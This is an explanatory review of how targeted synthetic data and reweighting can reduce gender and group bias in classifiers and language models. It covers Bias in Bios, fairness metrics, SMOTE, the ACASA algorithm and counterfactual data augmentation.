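# Using targeted synthetic data to reduce bias in AI models

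## What bias in training data is, and how generated data might correct it

Machine-learning models tend to reproduce the social bias in their training examples. A hiring model trained on past decisions can learn the discrimination in them, and a language model trained on web text can learn its stereotypes. One remedy is to add synthetic data, meaning training examples generated by a model or an algorithm rather than collected from the world. Researchers choose these examples to correct problems in the real data.

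The models that generate synthetic text and images learned from the same biased sources, so their output carries bias too. The usual argument for why training on that output can still make another model fairer is that a designer who knows what is wrong with a dataset can choose which examples to add, so the generating model doesn't have to supply that knowledge. How well this works depends on whether the dataset contains too few examples of a group or the wrong kind.

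### Too few examples, and stereotyped ones

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of online biographies, also called Bias in Bios, that has become a common test bed for work on synthetic data. The researchers searched the Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name and continue with "is a" and a job title. They collected 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, with a median length of 72 tokens (roughly, words). A classifier has to predict each person's occupation from the biography without its opening sentence. Each biography also has a gender label, male or female only, which the researchers took from the text; they acknowledge that this leaves out people who fit neither. Professors and journalists are fairly balanced between men and women, while nurses and software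 engineers are far from it, according to *How optimal transport can tackle gender biases in multi-class neural-network classifiers* (2023).

Take the surgeons. In the test portion of the data 14.6% of them are women, and if the training portion is similar, a classifier has few examples from which to learn what a woman surgeon's biography looks like. This is representation bias: some groups, or some combinations of group and outcome, have too few examples. (All the examples that share one group and one outcome, here women who are surgeons, form a group-label cell.) Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, measure it by comparing each group's share of the dataset, $P_D(a)$, with its share of a reference population, $P_P(a)$:

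$$B_{\text{rep}} = \sum_a P_D(a)\,\log\frac{P_D(a)}{P_P(a)}$$

The result is zero when the shares match. For the surgeons, it is about 0.28 if the reference is half women and half men. It could be much lower if the reference is the actual surgical workforce, and the data can't show which reference is right. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) makes the general point that correcting biased data requires either knowledge of how the measurement went wrong or a judgement about what the data would look like in an unbiased world.

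Now suppose somebody adds women surgeons until there are 1,000 of each gender. Against a half-and-half reference, the representation bias is gone. But suppose also that "compassionate" appears in 300 of the women's biographies and 100 of the men's, and "pioneering" the other way round. A model can still learn from these texts that women surgeons are kind and men surgeons are brilliant. This is a stereotyped association, a link in the data between a group and a trait or role, and it can persist even when the groups are equal in number. Zhang and colleagues call it stereotype leakage. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, compares how often a group word and a trait word occur together with how often they would if the two were unrelated:

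$$\text{PMI} = \log\frac{P(\text{both words together})}{P(\text{group word}) \times P(\text{trait word})}$$

In the invented example there are 800 pairings of a gender with one of the two words. Women are paired with "compassionate" in 300 of them, a probability of 0.375, compared with 0.25 if gender and word were unrelated. The PMI is log 1.5, or about 0.41. For men with "compassionate" it is log 0.5, or about −0.69, and having equal numbers of women and men does not change either figure.

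Real biographies of men and women also differ in wording, even when there are equal numbers of each. De-Arteaga and colleagues took the 21 occupations that had at least 1,000 training biographies of each gender, drew exactly 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each, and deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". They then trained classifiers to guess the gender. Chance would give 50%; a simple model that registers only which words appear reached 65.5%, and a neural network 68.2%. "Women", "husband" and "mother" were among the most predictive words. *Wikigender* (2022) reports a weaker effect for Wikipedia. With men and women balanced within each field of occupation, classifiers identified the gender correctly 55 to 60% of the time in most fields, and family words such as "spouse" and "child" pointed to women. Not all of this is stereotyping, since men and women may specialise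 differently within an occupation, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge.

Language models can write stories with more women in them and still follow gender stereotypes about jobs. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models for story openings about people in 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only 5. Yet in all ten models, the ranking of occupations by share of male characters matched people's stereotypes about jobs more closely than it matched actual US employment.

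Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, traced a similar pattern through the training of one open model, OLMo 3. They compared the base model, which has only learned to continue text, with versions from three later stages of training. When the prompt left gender open, the odds of a woman character were 3.14 times higher after the last stage than in the base model. The ranking of jobs by the odds of a woman character barely changed: relative to an artist, the odds were 8.21 times as high for a secretary and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. When the prompt stated the gender, the later stages made stories about men more varied in content by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, but stories about women by at most 0.27. Anyone who only counted women in these outputs would conclude that the model over-corrects, and would miss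 both the persistent job stereotypes and the smaller gain in variety for stories about women.

### Targeted and untargeted generation

The generator is the model that produces synthetic examples, and the target model is the model that trains on them. Often the target model already exists and the new examples only adjust it. This further training, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset, is called fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) combine real data $D_0$ and generated data $D_a$ into a training set $D$, where the generated share is $\gamma = |D_a|/|D|$. Fine-tuning a model $f$ on $D$ yields a new model $f^*$. They mainly study the case in which $f$ also generates $D_a$, so the generator and the target model start out as the same model.

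Synthetic data is likely to carry over the bias in real data because it is made to imitate that data. Van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023), in *Beyond Privacy*, define it as the output of a statistical model fitted to real data in order to mimic some part of its distribution. In a faithful imitation of Bias in Bios, about 14.6% of surgeons would be women, and they would be described the way the web describes them. Generated data can also be more biased than real data. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that generated pictures of people at work often exaggerated the gender imbalance in real occupations, and that prompts for gender-neutral professions often produced men. Li and colleagues call it bias inheritance when a model picks up such bias by training on generated data. According to *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), repeated rounds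 of this training can widen the disparities even while the model gets better at predicting text.

Generated data can be biased even when the prompt doesn't mention gender. Li and colleagues included a "neutral" condition, in which the prompt for biographies had no gender cues and made no attempt at balance, and it led to the largest disparities of any condition in their hiring task. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) similarly found that a language model's career essays uniformly defaulted to male when the prompt was neutral. Untargeted generation has this problem because it requests more data without specifying the group, so the results follow the generator's defaults.

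Targeted augmentation adds synthetic examples that the designer has chosen to correct a named imbalance or stereotype. Van Breugel and van der Schaar give the basic mechanism with age: a generator that has learned what people's data look like at each age can produce a population older or younger than the original. For the biographies, write $g$ for gender, $y$ for occupation and $x$ for the text. Then

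$$P(g, y, x) = P(g, y)\;P(x \mid g, y)$$

An untargeted generator determines both how many women surgeons there are and what each biography says. In a targeted design, a person decides the number of women surgeons, and the generator writes only the text of each biography.

The generator's bias can still enter through the synthetic biographies. Out of 1,000 surgeon biographies with the proportions above, 146 are about women and 854 about men, so balancing them takes 708 synthetic biographies of women. The generator then supplies 83% of the biographies of women. If it mostly describes women surgeons as warm and family-minded, the target model will be trained mostly on that portrayal of them. Balancing the counts can correct representation bias, at least in the data, but correcting a stereotyped association also requires control over what the biographies say.

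There is some evidence that instructions can change the content a model generates. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, a deliberately biased prompt produced occupational recommendations that fitted the gender stereotype at a rate of 0.740, against 0.351 for the neutral prompt. This shows that a prompt can strengthen a stereotype, but leaves open how well one can weaken it. One of the 13 image models, Amazon's Nova Canvas, came close to gender parity, so a strong skew is not inevitable. A designer can also alter the generator itself. *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* (2021) proposed training it on a weighted sum of two penalties, one for inaccurate data and one for data in which the rate of a favourable outcome differs between groups.

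### What "less biased" means

To tell whether any of this works, researchers need a measure of bias in the target model, and they use several. Suppose that 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women apply for a job, and a classifier accepts 80 of the men and 60 of the women. The Equal Opportunity gap is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. It compares true positive rates, the share of people with the favourable true outcome whom the classifier gets right. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced the criterion, which is met when

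$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = 1) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = 1)$$

where $A$ is the group, $Y$ the true outcome and $\hat Y$ the prediction. Their stricter version, equalized odds, requires equal false positive rates too.

De-Arteaga and colleagues computed the same kind of gap for occupations. Their simplest classifier correctly labelled 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. A recruiter who relied on it would make the imbalance worse, because women are 14.6% of the surgeons but 11.6% of those it correctly identifies.

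Demographic parity requires only that a classifier accept the same share of each group, regardless of qualifications. Hardt and colleagues object that a classifier can satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, which can easily happen when there is little training data on the second group. They also object that it can rule out a perfect predictor. If 100 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women are qualified, a classifier that makes no mistakes has no Equal Opportunity gap, but it accepts 50% of the men and 25% of the women. To equalise those rates, it has to reject qualified men, which opens an Equal Opportunity gap, or accept unqualified women, which lowers accuracy.

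Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group, or combination of group and label, where it is least accurate. It matters because small groups have little effect on average accuracy. For example, a classifier that is right about 96% of 950 male surgeons and 60% of 50 female surgeons has an overall accuracy of 94.2% but a worst-group accuracy of 60%.

These measures suit classifiers. For language models, *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) defines a stereotype score. One of its test items reads "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) and "fish" (meaningless). The score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotyped option a higher probability than its opposite, and 50 means no preference. A model that picks at random also scores 50, so *StereoSet* also reports how often the model ranks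 a meaningful option above the meaningless one.

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) is a related test made of 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as a discovery "you wouldn't expect" from a female astrophysicist or from a male one. Nangia and colleagues tested three models, which scored between 60.5 and 67.0. A model that scores 50 may still be biased, because strong preferences in opposite directions can cancel out, so they also look at how far apart the two sentences' scores are.

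Van Breugel and van der Schaar note that different notions of fairness usually cannot hold at the same time. "Less biased" therefore means less biased by a particular measure, and improvement on one of these measures is little evidence of improvement on the others.

Testing the target model on real data is more dependable than running the measures on the synthetic dataset alone, which can miss discrimination that appears in deployment. Van Breugel and van der Schaar give an example with four yes-or-no variables. A sensitive attribute $A$, say gender, influences a feature $B$, and $B$ together with another feature $C$ influences the outcome $Y$. If someone copies the real data but fills in $A$ by coin flip, gender is unrelated to the other variables in the copy. The data then look fair, and so do the predictions of a model trained and tested on them. In the real world $B$ still depends on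 gender, so the model discriminates indirectly by relying on $B$. With biographies, the equivalent would be to shuffle the gender labels and leave "husband" in the text. Van Breugel and van der Schaar say that a suitable generator can avoid the problem, but whoever makes the data then has to know where the target model will be deployed, and often they don't.

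## How adding examples to small groups changes a classifier

A classifier can have a large Equal Opportunity gap even if it isn't given anyone's gender and every label in its training data is correct. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, work out how this happens with two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, and when synthetic examples can narrow the gap. In a hiring dataset where women are the disadvantaged group, the four group-label cells are suitable men, unsuitable men, suitable women and unsuitable women. The classifier uses each person's features, but not their group, to estimate the probability that they are suitable, and accepts them if it is at least 0.5. The decision boundary separates the combinations of features it accepts from those it rejects.

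### How imbalance moves the decision boundary

Suppose 50% of the men in the training data are suitable but only 20% of the women. These percentages are the groups' base rates. The odds of being suitable are 1 to 1 for men and 1 to 4 for women, so the odds ratio between the groups, OR, is 4. Now take 200 people with the same features, of whom 70 are suitable, 35 men and 35 women. A well-fitted classifier gives each of them a score of 70/200, or 0.35, and rejects them all, including the 35 suitable women.

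Suppose a developer then adds suitable women to the data until the women's base rate is 50%, changing nothing else. This takes 80 suitable women for every 80 unsuitable ones, up from 20, so the number of suitable women quadruples. If the new women resemble the real ones, the 35 suitable women with these features become 140. Now 175 of the 305 people with these features are suitable, so their score is 0.57 and the classifier accepts them.

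Ma and colleagues derive the general rule. Let $w$ be women's share of the suitable people who have a given set of features. Equalising the base rates raises the log-odds of the score, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by

$$\log\big(1 + (\text{OR} - 1)\,w\big)$$

In the example, $w$ is 0.5, so the shift is log 2.5, or about 0.92, which raises the log-odds from −0.62 to 0.30. The shift is largest, at log 4 or about 1.39, where all the suitable people are women, and it is zero where none are.

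Because the shift is never negative, nobody goes from accepted to rejected. But the classifier can't tell men from women, so it also accepts more men. The gap narrows only if the newly accepted region contains a larger share of the suitable women than of the suitable men. If it contains 15% of the suitable women and 5% of the suitable men, a gap of 20 percentage points falls to 10. Ma and colleagues assume that women are over-represented among the suitable people just below the boundary. That is plausible when the boundary was fitted mostly to other people's data, but if the assumption is wrong, balancing can widen the gap. The classifier also accepts more unsuitable people, which the Equal Opportunity gap doesn't measure.

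Unequal group sizes can cause a gap even when the base rates are equal. Suppose 40% of the men and 70% of the women with a certain career break are suitable, and women are 10% of the people with that break. The classifier averages over both groups, so it gives everyone with the break a score of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.43 and rejects them. With equal numbers of men and women, the score would be 0.55. Adding women raises the score only because women with these features are more likely to be suitable than men with the same features. If they were equally likely, changing the group sizes would not change the score, and if women were less likely, adding them would lower it. A lower base rate among women makes that last case more likely, so the analysis equalises base rates first and group sizes second.

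In *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, Kumar and Rose (2026) report simulations that fit this account, with 1,000 runs per setting and 5,000 training cases in two groups. Every method of boosting the smaller group only added noise when features predicted the outcome the same way in both groups, but boosting could help when that relationship differed.

### Filling the cells, and what generator error costs

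Full balancing adds synthetic examples to each combination of group and label until all are as large as the largest. The main simulation by Ma and colleagues starts with 2,000 positive and 3,000 negative examples in group A, and 1,000 positive and 3,000 negative in group B. If group A were men, group B women, and positive examples suitable job candidates, full balancing would add 1,000 synthetic examples of suitable men and 2,000 of suitable women.

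With perfect synthetic examples, balancing the data works like lowering the passing score by different amounts for people with different features. The number of suitable men grows by half, and the number of suitable women triples. If all the suitable people with a given set of features are men, the odds of being suitable rise by a factor of 1.5, so a score of 0.40 before balancing is now enough to pass. If they are all women, the odds triple, and 0.25 is enough.

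Real generators make errors, which Ma and colleagues measure in each cell by the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between any event's probability under the synthetic distribution and its probability under the real one. If 10% of real suitable women have a career break but 25% of the synthetic ones do, the error is at least 0.15. A social stereotype in the synthetic examples also counts as generator error, because it makes the synthetic women differ from real ones.

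Their main theorem, in simplified form, is

$$\text{gap}_{\text{raw}} - \text{gap}_{\text{balanced}} \;\ge\; G - C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

Here $G$ is the gain from removing the imbalances in base rates, group sizes and outcomes, $\varepsilon$ is the overall generator error, and $C$ depends on how many cases lie close to the boundary. Balancing is sure to narrow the gap if $G$ is larger than $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Because of the square root, even small errors raise this threshold noticeably. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 puts it at a tenth of $C$, and reducing the error to a quarter of its value only halves the threshold.

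The theorem identifies what matters, but it is hard to use as a test because $G$ and $C$ depend on features of the real distribution that nobody knows in practice. Its bound also describes the worst case, so a particular generator's errors may do less harm than the bound allows, or even move the boundary in a helpful direction.

The overall error gives more weight to cells that need more synthetic data. In the simulation it is

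$$\varepsilon = \frac{1{,}000\,\varepsilon_{A+} + 2{,}000\,\varepsilon_{B+}}{12{,}000}$$

so an error in the synthetic suitable women counts twice as much as one in the synthetic suitable men. Unfortunately, the cell that needs the most synthetic examples is also the one with the fewest real examples for a generator to learn from. Sampling more from the generator doesn't solve this, since 2,000 synthetic women based on 1,000 real ones contain no independent information about women in general. When Ma and colleagues shrank the group B positives from 1,500 to 30 in another simulation, the results of balancing became unstable near the low end.

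Even a perfect generator can leave a gap, because balancing equalises the numbers in the cells without changing what the people in each cell are like. If 90% of suitable men and 75% of suitable women fall on the accepted side of the balanced boundary, the gap is 15 points, however many accurate examples someone adds. Ma and colleagues prove that as real data increases and generator error falls, the gap approaches that of the ideal balanced classifier, which may be well above zero. The part of the difference from that ideal that is due to limited data shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of real examples, and they prove that no method can do better in general.

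Balancing can also reduce accuracy, depending on the population. In a population where the four cells are equally common, a classifier trained on the balanced data has an error rate within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible. But in the original population, a classifier trained on the raw data may be more accurate. If suitable women are rare only because of how the data was collected, balancing may bring the data closer to the population that matters. If they are rare in that population as well, balancing means deliberately training the classifier for a different population.

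### SMOTE and reweighting

Much of the research on balancing uses a very simple generator. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, dates from 2002. It takes a real example $x_i$ from the small cell, picks one of its nearest neighbours $x_j$ in the same cell, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + u\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le u \le 1$$

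For example, setting $u = 1/3$ creates a synthetic person one third of the way between two real ones, so a 24-year-old with one previous offence and a 30-year-old with four produce a 26-year-old with two. A variant of this method called ADASYN creates more synthetic examples from real ones that have many neighbours in the majority class.

The theorem above is poorly suited to SMOTE, whose examples all lie on a finite number of line segments. With continuous features, their total variation distance from the real distribution can therefore be 1, the largest possible value, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that SMOTE need not meet their condition on generator error and present their SMOTE results as purely empirical.

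Reweighting is the main alternative to augmentation, and it needs no generator. It makes each existing example from a small cell count for more in the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. With 1,000 suitable women and 3,000 unsuitable ones, each suitable woman gets three times the weight of each unsuitable one. Plain oversampling, which repeats randomly chosen real examples, has the same effect on average. With a perfect generator and unlimited data, augmentation and reweighting minimise the same loss and produce the same classifier.

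Reweighting and adding synthetic examples can have different effects when data is limited. If the dataset has only 30 suitable women, reweighting multiplies the influence of those 30 people, along with whatever is unusual about them. A generator can cover sparse regions by creating combinations of features that nobody in the sample has. A generator trained on other data, such as a language model, can also supply information that the dataset lacks. SMOTE can't add such information because it uses only the examples it is given.

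*Synthetic Oversampling* (2024) tested language models for this purpose, adding between 400 and 3,600 generated examples per group. The classifier's loss fell steadily as the number of examples grew and was clearly lower than without augmentation. Training on additional real examples worked even better.

### How much to add

Full balancing is a convenient default, but it isn't always the best amount. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning*, study a simpler problem with one common outcome, one rare outcome and no groups. Their goal is a classifier that does well when both outcomes count equally. Imbalance and generator error each push the trained model away from that goal, and to a first approximation the total push is

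$$b = \left(\pi_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)s + \tilde\pi\, v$$

where $\pi_0$ is the common outcome's share of the augmented data and $\tilde\pi$ is the synthetic share. The vectors $s$ and $v$ give the direction and strength of the push from imbalance and from generator error. Full balancing sets $\pi_0$ to one half, which removes the first term and leaves the second.

In some problems $s$ is zero, so even severe imbalance does no harm and synthetic examples contribute only their errors. Ma and Zhang simulated such a case with 100 rare and 2,000 common examples. Adding examples from the true distribution steadily helped the classifier, but adding examples from SMOTE or two other imperfect generators failed to improve it and typically made it worse as more were added. One of the other two generators was nearly perfect, because it drew its noise from the true distribution and only had to estimate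 the average from the 100 real examples.

When $s$ and $v$ lie along the same line, the right amount of synthetic data can make them cancel. In one worked example, the common cases centre on 0, the rare ones on 1, and the synthetic rare ones on 0.5, so the synthetic cases look too much like the common ones. Adding enough synthetic cases to balance the groups leaves an error that no amount of real data can remove. Adding four times as many eliminates it, because past the balancing point the first term changes sign and offsets the second. If the generator's errors are at right angles to the imbalance, no amount of synthetic data can fix them.

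Nobody knows these directions in advance, so Ma and Zhang recommend trying several amounts and keeping the one with the lowest loss on held-out real data. They tested this by predicting death, sepsis and septic shock in 50,857 hospital admissions. With logistic regression, a standard model that adds up weighted features, the best amount was sometimes below the balancing amount, sometimes close to it and sometimes above it. With a support vector machine, another standard classifier, the best amount for predicting death was often 40 to 60% of the balancing amount. Choosing the amount by held-out loss came close to the best result in each case.

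Ma and colleagues apply the same idea to the four cells and to fairness. Their algorithm, Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation (ACASA), looks for the amounts of synthetic data that minimise the Equal Opportunity gap without losing too much accuracy.

1. Split the real data into three parts. For any proposed set of amounts, train the generator and the classifier on two parts and measure the gap and the error on the third, rotating until each part has served as the test.
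2. Start with no synthetic data, then try changing the amount in one cell at a time, in steps of 20% of the largest cell.
3. Discard any change that leaves accuracy more than one percentage point below its level without augmentation. Of the rest, take the change with the smallest gap, provided it improves the gap by more than 0.003.
4. If no single change qualifies, search nearby combinations of amounts. If none of those qualifies either, stop and train the final classifier on all the data.

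The algorithm can undo an earlier addition but never deletes real examples. It measures the loss of accuracy against the classifier without augmentation, so small losses can't accumulate from step to step. Its weak point is again the smallest cell. In the simulation, each estimate of group B's true positive rate uses about 333 held-out people, but with 30 positives in the whole dataset it would use only 10. Ma and colleagues prove that the chosen amounts are close to optimal under certain conditions, but their error bound loosens as the smallest cell shrinks.

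### Simulations, and a disagreement about SMOTE

The main simulation used logistic regression with 15 features and a test set of 5,000 people from each cell. The table gives averages over 200 runs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Training data | Equal Opportunity gap | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.280 | 0.619 | 0.771 |
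| Full balance, reweighting | 0.236 | 0.735 | 0.792 |
| Full balance, SMOTE | 0.214 | 0.756 | 0.813 |
| Full balance, ADASYN | 0.206 | 0.758 | 0.816 |
| ACASA, reweighting | 0.167 | 0.731 | 0.806 |
| ACASA, SMOTE | 0.145 | 0.753 | 0.821 |
| ACASA, ADASYN | 0.153 | 0.752 | 0.821 |

Choosing the amounts adaptively reduced the gap more than choosing SMOTE over reweighting did. With full balancing, SMOTE's gap was 0.022 smaller than reweighting's, while moving from full balancing to ACASA cut the gap by about 0.07 with either method. ACASA with reweighting, which generates no new examples, had a smaller gap than full balancing with SMOTE.

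The rise in accuracy from 0.619 to about 0.75 is partly due to the test set, in which half the people are positive, compared with a third in the training data. The raw classifier would score higher on a population like the training data.

A small gap can also mean that the classifier does badly on both groups. In the simulation that reduced the number of positive examples in group B, the raw classifier's gap grew and then fell, because the classifier missed more and more of the positive cases in both groups.

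Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, reach a different verdict on SMOTE. They derive upper bounds on the extra error after rebalancing, and the bound for SMOTE has an additional term of order

$$N_1^{-1/d}$$

where $N_1$ is the number of real rare cases and $d$ the number of features. With 1,000 cases and two features the term is about 0.03. With 15 features it is about 0.63, and halving it would take 32,768 times as many cases. They conclude that plain oversampling should generally do better than SMOTE except when there are few features, and they support this with experiments. The simulation above also has 1,000 real cases in its smallest cell and 15 features, yet SMOTE did better than reweighting, the close relative of plain oversampling.

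The two results don't strictly contradict each other. A worse upper bound doesn't prove a worse outcome, and Xia and Klusowski assume that the kind of model used can represent the correct answer. According to *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (Ma, Lyu and Zhang, 2026), this assumption matters a great deal. If the model can represent the correct answer, training on the raw data already targets the best possible ranking of cases, so augmentation has little to add. Otherwise, the model can only approximate it, and changing the balance of the data can lead to an approximation that ranks cases better. Moving the cutoff can't improve the ranking, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

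The simulation probably belongs to the second situation. Logistic regression draws a straight boundary, and the data came from four clusters in different positions, with many outliers. This would explain why both kinds of rebalancing improved the AUROC. SMOTE may have improved it more because of the outliers, which were most common in the smallest cell. Reweighting triples their influence there, while SMOTE puts its new points between real ones.

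In an independent comparison, Kumar and Rose balanced the groups but not the four cells. In their simulations where the groups differed, reweighting, plain oversampling and SMOTE all improved the ranking of cases in the small group. CTGAN, a neural network that learns to produce realistic table rows, helped much less, so a more elaborate generator isn't necessarily better. The true positive rate, on which the Equal Opportunity gap depends, improved less consistently than the ranking.

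*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations that reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups with higher base rates. The paper adds that reweighting may instead correct a harm when the labels undercount a group's true cases, for instance because doctors screen its members less often. In the ideal case, augmentation minimizes the same loss as reweighting, so switching to synthetic data is unlikely to remove the risk.

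### Tests on real records

Ma and colleagues also tested ACASA on court records. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the dataset, which covers defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates their risk of reoffending. The task was to predict who would reoffend within two years, with men as group A and women as group B. The classifier, again logistic regression, used age, the number of previous offences, three counts of juvenile offences and whether the charge was a felony, but not sex, race or the COMPAS score. The researchers repeated the experiment over 100 random splits of the data, using reweighting, SMOTE and a diffusion model, which generates records by gradually removing noise.

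With all three methods, full balancing narrowed the average Equal Opportunity gap and ACASA narrowed it further. Most of ACASA's improvement came with its first accepted change, which suggests that an addition to a single cell often produced most of the benefit. SMOTE again had a smaller gap than reweighting. The diffusion model did about as well as SMOTE when the constraint was on accuracy. It had the smallest gap when the constraint was on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of predictive quality that doesn't reward a classifier for always guessing the more common outcome.

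A "positive" in this dataset is a person who reoffends, so the gap compares the shares of male and female reoffenders whom the classifier flags. If balancing closes the gap by making the classifier flag more women, some of those women would not have reoffended. Whether that is fairer depends on what happens to the people flagged.

After training, Ma and colleagues set separate cutoffs for men and women, choosing the pair that gave the best predictions while keeping the gap below a chosen limit. With these cutoffs, the fully balanced classifiers sometimes predicted less well than the one trained on raw data, while the ACASA versions predicted better. A likely reason is that full balancing trains for a population in which reoffending women are as common as any other cell, which was far from true of the test population.

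Separate cutoffs for each group can replace synthetic data as well as supplement it. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation*, a small workshop paper, reports 1.5 to 4% higher balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases) from group-specific cutoffs than from SMOTE or CTGAN. But whoever applies the cutoffs has to know each person's group and treat people with identical scores differently, whereas a classifier trained on augmented data applies one rule to everybody.

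Results on medical records are less encouraging. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested twelve fairness methods, including SMOTE and reweighting, with seven types of classifier. On artificial datasets, each built to contain a bias that a particular method should correct, single methods usually helped a little, narrowing the equalized-odds gap by 0.0175 on average. They then used the records of 11,160 real patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, to predict who would have a stroke within two years. Only 22.3% of the single-method runs narrowed the gap between groups defined by race and gender, and on average the gap widened by 0.072. The single-method results they selected as best include a support vector machine with reweighting but no run with SMOTE.

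These averages cover all the methods, so they don't measure how well SMOTE or reweighting works alone. The test was also deliberately hard, with training and test patients from different states and different years. Black patients made up 9% of the training set and 28% of the test set, and the stroke rate rose from 7% to 15%. ACASA would have had trouble here too, because it chooses its amounts by validating on data from the training population, which can't show how patients in other states will differ.

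## Text in which only the person's group is changed

Reweighting and SMOTE learn what a small cell looks like from the few real examples in it. Text offers another source, because a biography of a male surgeon can become a biography of a female surgeon if someone changes "he" to "she". Counterfactual data augmentation, or CDA, makes such copies on a large scale. It copies an example, changes the person's group, keeps everything else, including the label, and trains the model on both versions. (Edits that reverse the correct label are a different technique.)

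### Why the copies break a learned link

Let $n(g, z, y)$ be the number of examples with group $g$, other wording $z$ and label $y$. If every example gets a swapped copy, the new counts for women ($f$) and men ($m$) are

$$n'(f, z, y) = n'(m, z, y) = n(f, z, y) + n(m, z, y)$$

Adding a gender-swapped copy of every biography makes each combination of wording and label equally common for women and men, so a word like "she" no longer helps a classifier predict the label. For example, 146 biographies of female surgeons and 854 of male surgeons become 1,000 of each. The copies also remove stereotyped associations. If "compassionate" appeared in 300 biographies of women and 100 of men, it now appears in 400 of each, and its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with either gender falls to zero.

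This only works for the words that the swap changes. Suppose the swap leaves "netball" alone, and 10 of the 100 biographies that mention netball belong to surgeons. Adding a swapped copy of each biography makes that 20 out of 200, which is still 10%. If most people who mention netball are women, a classifier can still underrate the surgeons among them, whatever their pronouns. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports a similar problem in hiring, where subtle sociocultural markers in anonymised resumes led to demographic bias.

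The copies may also be unrealistic, since a woman surgeon's biography may not read like a man's with a few words changed. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the wording of men's and women's biographies differs by more than names, pronouns and titles. A swap would change some of the other clues, such as "husband", but any difference it misses is a form of generator error.

### Word lists and where they fail

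Early versions of CDA used lists of paired words. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Zhao and colleagues (2018), who swapped gendered words in the training data of coreference systems, which work out whom a pronoun refers to. Zhao and colleagues' test, WinoBias, consists of sentence pairs that differ only in the gender of a pronoun (*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, 2026). In some pairs the grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to, and in others a system may rely on stereotypes about jobs.

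Lu and colleagues (2018) extended the swaps to other language tasks, and Zmigrod and colleagues (2019) adapted them to languages with grammatical gender. In Spanish, "el médico cansado" (the tired doctor) becomes "la médica cansada" if the doctor is a woman. All three words change, so a program that replaced only the noun would produce an ungrammatical phrase.

English is easier, but a single invented sentence shows several problems:

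- **Original:** Maria trained at a women's college, and her mentors hired her before she gave birth.
- **Swapped:** Maria trained at a men's college, and his mentors hired him before he gave birth.

In "her mentors hired her", the first "her" has to become "his" and the second "him". A list that pairs each word with only one other would produce "his mentors hired his", so the program needs to identify each word's grammatical role. "Maria" still indicates a woman unless the program also swaps names. The new sentence also describes a man giving birth, which is nearly always false.

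The lists can contain stereotypes. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) note that some lists treat "nurse" as a female word, and others include animal pairs such as "cow" and "bull". They checked a widely used list of 222 gendered pairs and kept 171.

### Rewriting the passage with a language model

A language model can adjust the rest of the sentence to fit the new group. Karri and Mallireddy (2025), in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, give the example of a man who "mans the grill". A word swap produces a woman who "mans the grill", while their method has her "tend" it. In another example, bridesmaids help a bride zip up her wedding dress. A word swap produces a groom being zipped into a wedding dress, while their method has the groomsmen help him with his tie.

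Their third example is less successful. A female obstetrician advises a pregnant patient, and the word swap turns both of them into men. The rewrite keeps the patient a woman and drops the pronoun that showed the obstetrician's gender. The rewritten sentence is fluent and true, but it isn't a counterfactual copy because it doesn't switch anyone's gender.

LGSA prompts GPT-4 to rewrite each example twice, with instructions to change only markers of the person's group, such as names and pronouns, and to keep the label, add no facts and avoid stereotypes. Automatic checks then discard rewrites that are ungrammatical, toxic, stereotyped or nearly identical to others. Where a classifier checks the new group or the label, it must be at least 75% confident. People review about 5% of the rewrites that pass.

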